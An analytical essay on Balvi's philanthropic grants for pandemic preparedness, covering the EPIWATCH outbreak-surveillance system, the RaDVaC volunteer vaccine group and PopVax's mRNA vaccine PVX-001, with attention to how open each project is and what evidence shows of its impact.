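In May 2022, Balvi gave the University of New South Wales $4 million, which set up an initiative called Shiba Inu OSINT EPIWATCH. OSINT stands for open-source intelligence, which means information from public sources such as news sites and social media. This is different from open-source software, whose programmers publish the code under a licence that lets other people use and change it. Analysts can gather open-source intelligence with software whose code is secret.

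UNSW has blurred the distinction by calling EPIWATCH "an open source outbreak observatory". Its code does not appear to be open, as no public repository or open licence could be found. UNSW's *EPIWATCH®* presents the system to investors as a staff-led spinout with two paying subscribers. In InnovationAus' *EpiWatch, the AI-driven early warning system for epidemics*, project leader Raina MacIntyre described an intellectual property plan that would protect what the partners had already developed. Even if UNSW released all its own code, outsiders might not be able to rebuild the system freely, because it relies partly on proprietary models from OpenAI, according to the 2025 review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*.

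EPIWATCH is less open than the kind of tool Buterin described in 2022, which he said amateurs in any country could improve and extend. Amateurs can view its public map of outbreaks, but they cannot adapt the software without the code. Still, subscriptions might keep EPIWATCH running when grants end, and his later phrase "maximal viable open-source" allows for charging for access.

Balvi's money has made EPIWATCH easier to use outside the English-speaking world. The system could search in 52 languages, but health workers had to read the results in English. UNSW's *Pandemic early warning tool launches in Hindi language* (2023) reported that Buterin had given another $2 million that year for dashboards in Indian languages. The Hindi version, the first not in English, came out in September 2023.

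*Analysis of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in EPIWATCH®* (Dhakal, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's reports of outbreaks in Nepal in the year before and the year after it began to scan Nepali articles in October 2021. The reports rose from 42 to 271, which gives some idea of what local languages add. Balvi supports one of the authors, but the developers had added the Nepali search terms before its first gift, so the grant did not cause the increase.

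A large part of the rise was probably due to changes in EPIWATCH rather than to more disease or more news about it. Leaving out Covid, alerts for Nepal from HealthMap, a rival system, barely changed between the two years, from 71 to 76, while EPIWATCH's reports rose from 20 to 155. But Nepali-language articles can't explain the whole rise, because they account for at most 223 of the 460 reports that EPIWATCH produced between the change and June 2023.

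Having more reports does not necessarily make a count more accurate. In the second year, EPIWATCH counted over 28,000 dengue cases, while Nepal's official hospital-based system counted 8,923. For acute gastroenteritis, EPIWATCH counted only 470 cases, while the official system counted 11,341. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that official figures are generally more credible than those in news articles, and they ran no statistical tests.

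Early warning depends more on timing than on the number of reports. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) describes 310 outbreaks, found using EPIWATCH, whose cause was unknown at the time. One was a cluster of pneumonia in Argentina in August 2022, later traced to Legionella bacteria. EPIWATCH picked up reports of it about a week before the authorities notified the World Health Organization. This was a success, but the researchers chose the example after the event and did not count false alarms. Most of the study period also came before Balvi's gift.

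### Whether other funders had neglected the work

Other funders were also interested in clean air but were spending far less on it. Open Philanthropy gave $60,000 for a meeting of experts on far-UVC in November 2022, the same month that Maryland announced Balvi's $9.4 million gift. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2023)* (2023) records another $165,000 in February 2023 for a larger meeting to draw up a research agenda. Balvi's gift was about 42 times as large as the two combined. Open Philanthropy may have spent more on clean air than these two grants, but in 2023 it was still collecting information to decide what to fund.

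The US government's Pacific Northwest laboratory also bought 13 lamps between February and July 2022, before the Maryland gift. In a second round of tests, it found that better reflectors could cut the energy use of some upper-room fixtures by 75%, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Publishes Second Round of Germicidal Ultraviolet Product Test Results*. The laboratory studied the hardware, whereas Milton's team works on public health and on persuading people to use it.

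The case that other funders neglected this research is weaker at San Diego. Prather has run a centre with National Science Foundation money since 2009, and federal agencies helped pay for the river study. But the centre concentrates on how airborne particles affect the environment, so Balvi's money may have made more difference to the work on disease.

MacIntyre told InnovationAus that EPIWATCH had run out of money in 2019, so nobody was monitoring the system when Covid began to spread. She believes it could have picked up a signal in mid-November if analysts had been in place. But she also said that similar systems were "springing up everywhere by 2021". Early warning was already a popular cause when Balvi made its gift in 2022, although EPIWATCH (2023) still listed dependence on grants among the system's limitations.

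## Open-source vaccines: RaDVaC and PopVax

In May 2022, Balvi gave $2.5 million to the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), a volunteer group that publishes vaccine designs for anyone to use. It also made a much larger grant to PopVax, a company in Hyderabad. Because San Diego's public-domain terms do not cover vaccines, these two grants are the best evidence of how open Balvi requires the medicines it funds to be.

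The geneticist Preston Estep launched RaDVaC in spring 2020 with three colleagues connected to Harvard Medical School. The Harvard Crimson's *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) describes the 59-page report explaining the group's vaccine and how to make it. The report had five authors from Harvard and 34 anonymous ones. They did not promise that the vaccine was safe or effective. Members of the group tested the vaccine on themselves. It used peptides (short pieces of protein) carried by tiny self-assembling particles. RaDVaC chose these ingredients because they were cheap, easy to buy and safe to store without special facilities.

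Conventional funders would have reason to hesitate. A design that anyone may copy gives investors nothing to sell, and a few volunteers who vaccinate themselves can't show that a vaccine works, because they have no comparison group. RaDVaC's members later agreed that they needed to produce more data they could share. They had raised some money elsewhere, including a private grant of $100,000, but Balvi gave them $2.5 million.

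RaDVaC later published several nasal vaccines against Omicron variants and worked on trials in which researchers vaccinate animals and then deliberately infect them. Once other Covid vaccines were plentiful, it turned to making RNA vaccines cheaper and easier to produce. Its website covers nothing after 2022. There seems to be no public account of what Balvi's money achieved, so other vaccine developers can learn little from the grant.

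### How PVX-001 reached a human trial

Soham Sankaran founded PopVax in late 2021 with a computer science degree, an unfinished robotics doctorate and no training in biology. In *How do you make a 250x better vaccine at 1/10 the cost?*, an Owl Posting interview from about early 2025, he explained why he had raised no money in India. The usual government grant for a new biotech company was about $60,000, and larger grants went to companies at or near their first human trial. Venture capital funds had no biotech specialists to judge his work, and billionaires told him that the government should pay.

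Sankaran (2026) writes in *PopVax Goes Clinical* that the Gates Foundation was the first to take a chance on him, with $100,000. He also writes that he first spoke with Buterin and the Balvi team about five years before the piece, around the time Buterin was setting up the fund.

According to PopVax, Balvi and the Gates Foundation together put $20 million into its Covid vaccine, PVX-001. The company does not give the split. The foundation's records list grants to PopVax of $100,000 (*PopVax Private Limited*, 2021), $1.15 million (*PopVax Private Limited*, 2023) and $3.6 million (*PopVax Private Limited*, 2025), for a total of $4.85 million. If the $20 million includes all three grants and no others from the foundation, Balvi gave about $15.2 million.

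Balvi's share of the $20 million was probably higher, at about $18.8 million. PopVax received a separate $6 million for its technology and other vaccines from the Gates Foundation, Renaissance Philanthropy and BARDA, a US government agency that funds medicines for health emergencies. The Gates Foundation's 2025 grant fits that description better, so it was probably not part of the $20 million. Even the lower estimate of Balvi's share is more than the $15 million it gave to PolyBio or to San Diego.

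PVX-001 is meant to protect people against future variants of the Covid virus as well as current ones. Like Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, it contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Tiny droplets of fat, called lipid nanoparticles, deliver the mRNA to cells, which make the protein. Part of this protein is an altered version of the piece of the virus that attaches to human cells. Copies of the protein assemble themselves into a ball that resembles a virus but can't reproduce.

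The ball displays many copies of the viral piece close together, which provokes a stronger antibody response that often works against more variants. Gardasil 9, a vaccine against HPV, uses similar balls, but its manufacturer has to assemble and purify them outside the body, which Sankaran says can take up to four years. PopVax leaves the assembly to the patient's cells and can produce a batch in about a week.

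In mice, a version based on the original strain produced more than 20 times the level of virus-blocking antibodies that the same dose of mRNA from an approved vaccine did. The antibodies also worked against the Gamma, Lambda and Omicron BA.1 variants. These results are promising, but BA.1 dates from late 2021, and mice often respond to vaccines differently from people. Most people also have some immunity from earlier infections or vaccines, which makes a large improvement harder to achieve.

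In November 2024, PopVax announced that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, would sponsor and run the first human trial. The trial was part of Project NextGen, a US government programme for better Covid vaccines. PopVax expected the trial to begin in early 2025, but it never did. By March 2025, the new US administration had put the whole programme in doubt (*Mucosal Covid Vaccine Trials Progress*, 2025). Bastian (2026), in *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax*, wrote that the administration had apparently cancelled PopVax's trial.

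The reason for the cancellation is not public. Hostility to mRNA may have played a part, since the administration also cut research on mRNA vaccines. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had called them ineffective against Covid, and a scientist interviewed for the article said he was wrong. The NIH institute went ahead with a Project NextGen trial of OCU500, a nasal and inhaled vaccine based on a chimpanzee virus, according to the vaccine blog Absolutely Maybe. The survival of this one non-mRNA trial is weak evidence of a bias against mRNA.

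PopVax then took its vaccine to Australia, where an ethics committee can approve a first human trial without an application to the national regulator. In March 2026, the cryptocurrency news site Live Bitcoin News reported that the company had made the trial doses in Hyderabad. The first two volunteers received the vaccine in Melbourne on 31 August, about a year and a half after the American trial was due to start. By 6 October, 14 of the planned 36 volunteers had received a dose, and none had suffered a serious adverse event.

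A trial of this size can detect common side effects but not rare ones. If a serious reaction affected one person in 100, there would be about a 70% chance that none of 36 vaccinated people would have it (0.99^36). The trial will also show which variants the volunteers' antibodies can block, but it is far too small to show whether the vaccine prevents illness.

### What another manufacturer would need

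Someone with the source code of a program can usually run it within minutes, but a manufacturer with the genetic sequence of an mRNA vaccine still has much to do before it can make a dose. The manufacturer knows which protein the vaccine produces, but may need licences for patents on the protein, the mRNA or the production method.

It also needs the delivery chemistry, since bare mRNA breaks down quickly in the body. PVX-001 uses PVXL-150, a lipid that PopVax designed, so an exact copy requires the lipid's chemical structure and a way to make it. Making the vaccine also takes know-how, such as how to mix the ingredients, purify the result and test each batch. Companies often keep this secret instead of patenting it, because patents expire and require them to publish the invention.

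The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, argues that sharing must cover production secrets as well as patents. Otherwise a company could open its patents and still be the only one able to make the product. The group wants contracts to guarantee that every aspect of production will be open, which is a stricter standard than publishing a sequence or promising not to sue.

Peter Hotez, Maria Elena Bottazzi and their team in Houston developed Corbevax, a Covid vaccine that a poor country could afford, without patenting it. India agreed to buy at least 300 million doses from the manufacturer Biological E for less than $2 each, according to The Texas Tribune's *From obscurity to a Nobel Prize nomination* (2022). The US government was paying Pfizer about $20 a dose. Patents can't explain the whole difference, since Corbevax uses an older technology and Biological E makes it in India,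 where costs are lower.

Devex's *How a Texas team created the first open source COVID-19 shot* reported that the Houston team published "every aspect" of its vaccine. But Biological E worked out its own production and trial plans with the Indian regulator, and it decides how to publish the trial results. Another company could start from the Houston design, but without Biological E's help it would have to develop its own full-scale process and satisfy its own regulator. Corbevax also contains CpG 1018, an ingredient from the American company Dynavax that strengthens the immune response. A manufacturer would have to buy it or find a substitute, which would require more testing.

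Clinical trials are usually the most expensive part of developing a vaccine. Sankaran told Owl Posting that a large drug company spends about $1 billion to develop a new vaccine, and that he thinks PopVax could develop one for a quarter of that. Even $250 million is more than the $200 million Buterin had available in his two rounds of Covid funding. Other backers will therefore have to pay for most of the later trials of PVX-001. Those backers may have to be governments or donors, because rivals could copy the vaccine.

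### PopVax's promise and its investors

PopVax had not published the design of PVX-001 by October 2026. Sankaran wrote that the vaccine would become open source after the first trial. Bastian quotes the fullest version of the promise, in which PopVax says it will release enough design and manufacturing information for others to produce the vaccine and build on it. The company also says it "will not enforce any of our intellectual property rights" against people who do this for a betacoronavirus vaccine. The betacoronaviruses include the viruses that cause Covid, SARS and MERS.

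This promise is better than a simple patent waiver because it covers manufacturing. It also appears to have become broader. In the Owl Posting interview, Sankaran spoke of not enforcing PopVax's rights on "that specific vaccine", but the later wording would let a manufacturer adapt the design for a new relative of SARS.

But a company's stated plan is less secure than a licence. There seems to be no public contract between Balvi and PopVax, so readers can't check whether Balvi can enforce the promise or whether it would bind a future owner of the patents. PopVax also can't waive patents that belong to other companies. Waiting until the trial ends also delays the help that other manufacturers could get from the design.

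The limit to betacoronaviruses makes it easier for PopVax to raise money from investors. It has sold more than $7.5 million of equity, with Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the lead investor. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advised on the investment. PopVax can charge for the other products it is developing, which are vaccines against hepatitis C, tuberculosis, Strep A and influenza, and cancer treatments. Sankaran told Owl Posting that the best vaccines earn between $2 billion and $8 billion a year. Giving away one Covid vaccine may cost the investors little by comparison, and a successful trial would show that the underlying technology is safe in people.

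The two aims could still conflict. PopVax uses much of the same technology in its other vaccines, so competitors could learn a good deal about those from complete instructions for PVX-001. Patents could stop a competitor from selling a copy of PopVax's influenza vaccine, but PopVax could not make its production methods secret again. It therefore has a commercial reason to publish less than another manufacturer would need. The best test of its promise will be whether an independent manufacturer can make PVX-001 from the published instructions.

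Balvi has also helped fund a business whose profits will go to others. PopVax is also targeting hepatitis C, tuberculosis, Strep A and malaria, which together kill 2.4 million people a year, by the count Sankaran gave in March 2026. New vaccines against these diseases could do far more good than another Covid vaccine. That is a strong reason to fund PopVax, but it does not make the vaccines open-source.

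Balvi seems to have funded PopVax without taking a share of the company. Sankaran said in the interview that PopVax had not sold any equity, although Balvi had already paid for most of the work on the Covid vaccine. Balvi is not among the investors that PopVax has named since.

Intercept, a $500 million fund dating from June 2026, supports work on respiratory viruses through both grants and equity. Owning shares allows a fund to recover money from its successes and spend it on new projects, whereas Balvi does not get its grants back. But a shareholder also benefits when a company keeps competitors out. A fund like Intercept can protect openness only if it makes openness a term of its investments and accepts lower returns.

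### Whether respiratory viruses are still neglected

Intercept alone has two and a half times as much money as Buterin had in his two rounds, so it is hard to call the whole field neglected. In August 2026, Bastian counted 11 trials of next-generation Covid vaccines, in six countries, that were recruiting or about to start. One of PopVax's rivals is GBP511, a vaccine against the wider family of SARS viruses. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) describes a trial of about 368 people, roughly ten times as many as PopVax plans to enroll. The trial began in January and includes a comparison with Pfizer's vaccine.

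RNA vaccines have other backers in Asia. The South Korean government is paying for one, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, announced a grant to another Indian company, Immunoscript, in *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026). Immunoscript's vaccine does not need a freezer, which makes it easier to deliver in poor countries. PopVax has a similar aim and describes its nanoparticles as stable in a fridge.

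Private investors are much less interested. Sankaran said that biotech investors at an industry party liked hearing about machine learning but lost interest as soon as his colleague mentioned vaccines. Vaccine investment surged during Covid but soon faded, and the US government has since pulled back too. PopVax had a different problem in 2021, when Covid vaccines were attracting a great deal of money but very little of it was available to an Indian company whose founder had no track record in biology.

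Open-source vaccines are still rare, and PVX-001 is the only vaccine that Bastian's August update describes as open source. Balvi's money may therefore have affected who will be able to make a broadly protective Covid vaccine more than whether anyone develops one.

### The risk of misuse

Some biological knowledge can help people cause harm as well as prevent it, and it can't be withdrawn once it is public. The risk depends heavily on what a scientist publishes. PVX-001 makes the body produce a particle that can't reproduce, so instructions for making the vaccine are far less dangerous than research on how to make a virus spread more easily. But general laboratory methods can serve more than one purpose, which is a reason to review the details before publishing them, even when the product is a vaccine.

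Buterin does not seem to have answered this objection directly for vaccines. His closest response is that restrictions on AI models and gene-synthesis machines are fragile, which suggests that he would rather build defences than rely on secrecy. PopVax similarly argues that rapid vaccine design and production in many places would help protect the world against engineered pathogens.

Fragile restrictions can still gain time, however, and vaccines have been slow to arrive. PopVax gave its first human dose nearly five years after it was founded. It spent much of that time building technology it can reuse, so its next vaccine should be quicker, but in an outbreak that vaccine would have to be ready within months.
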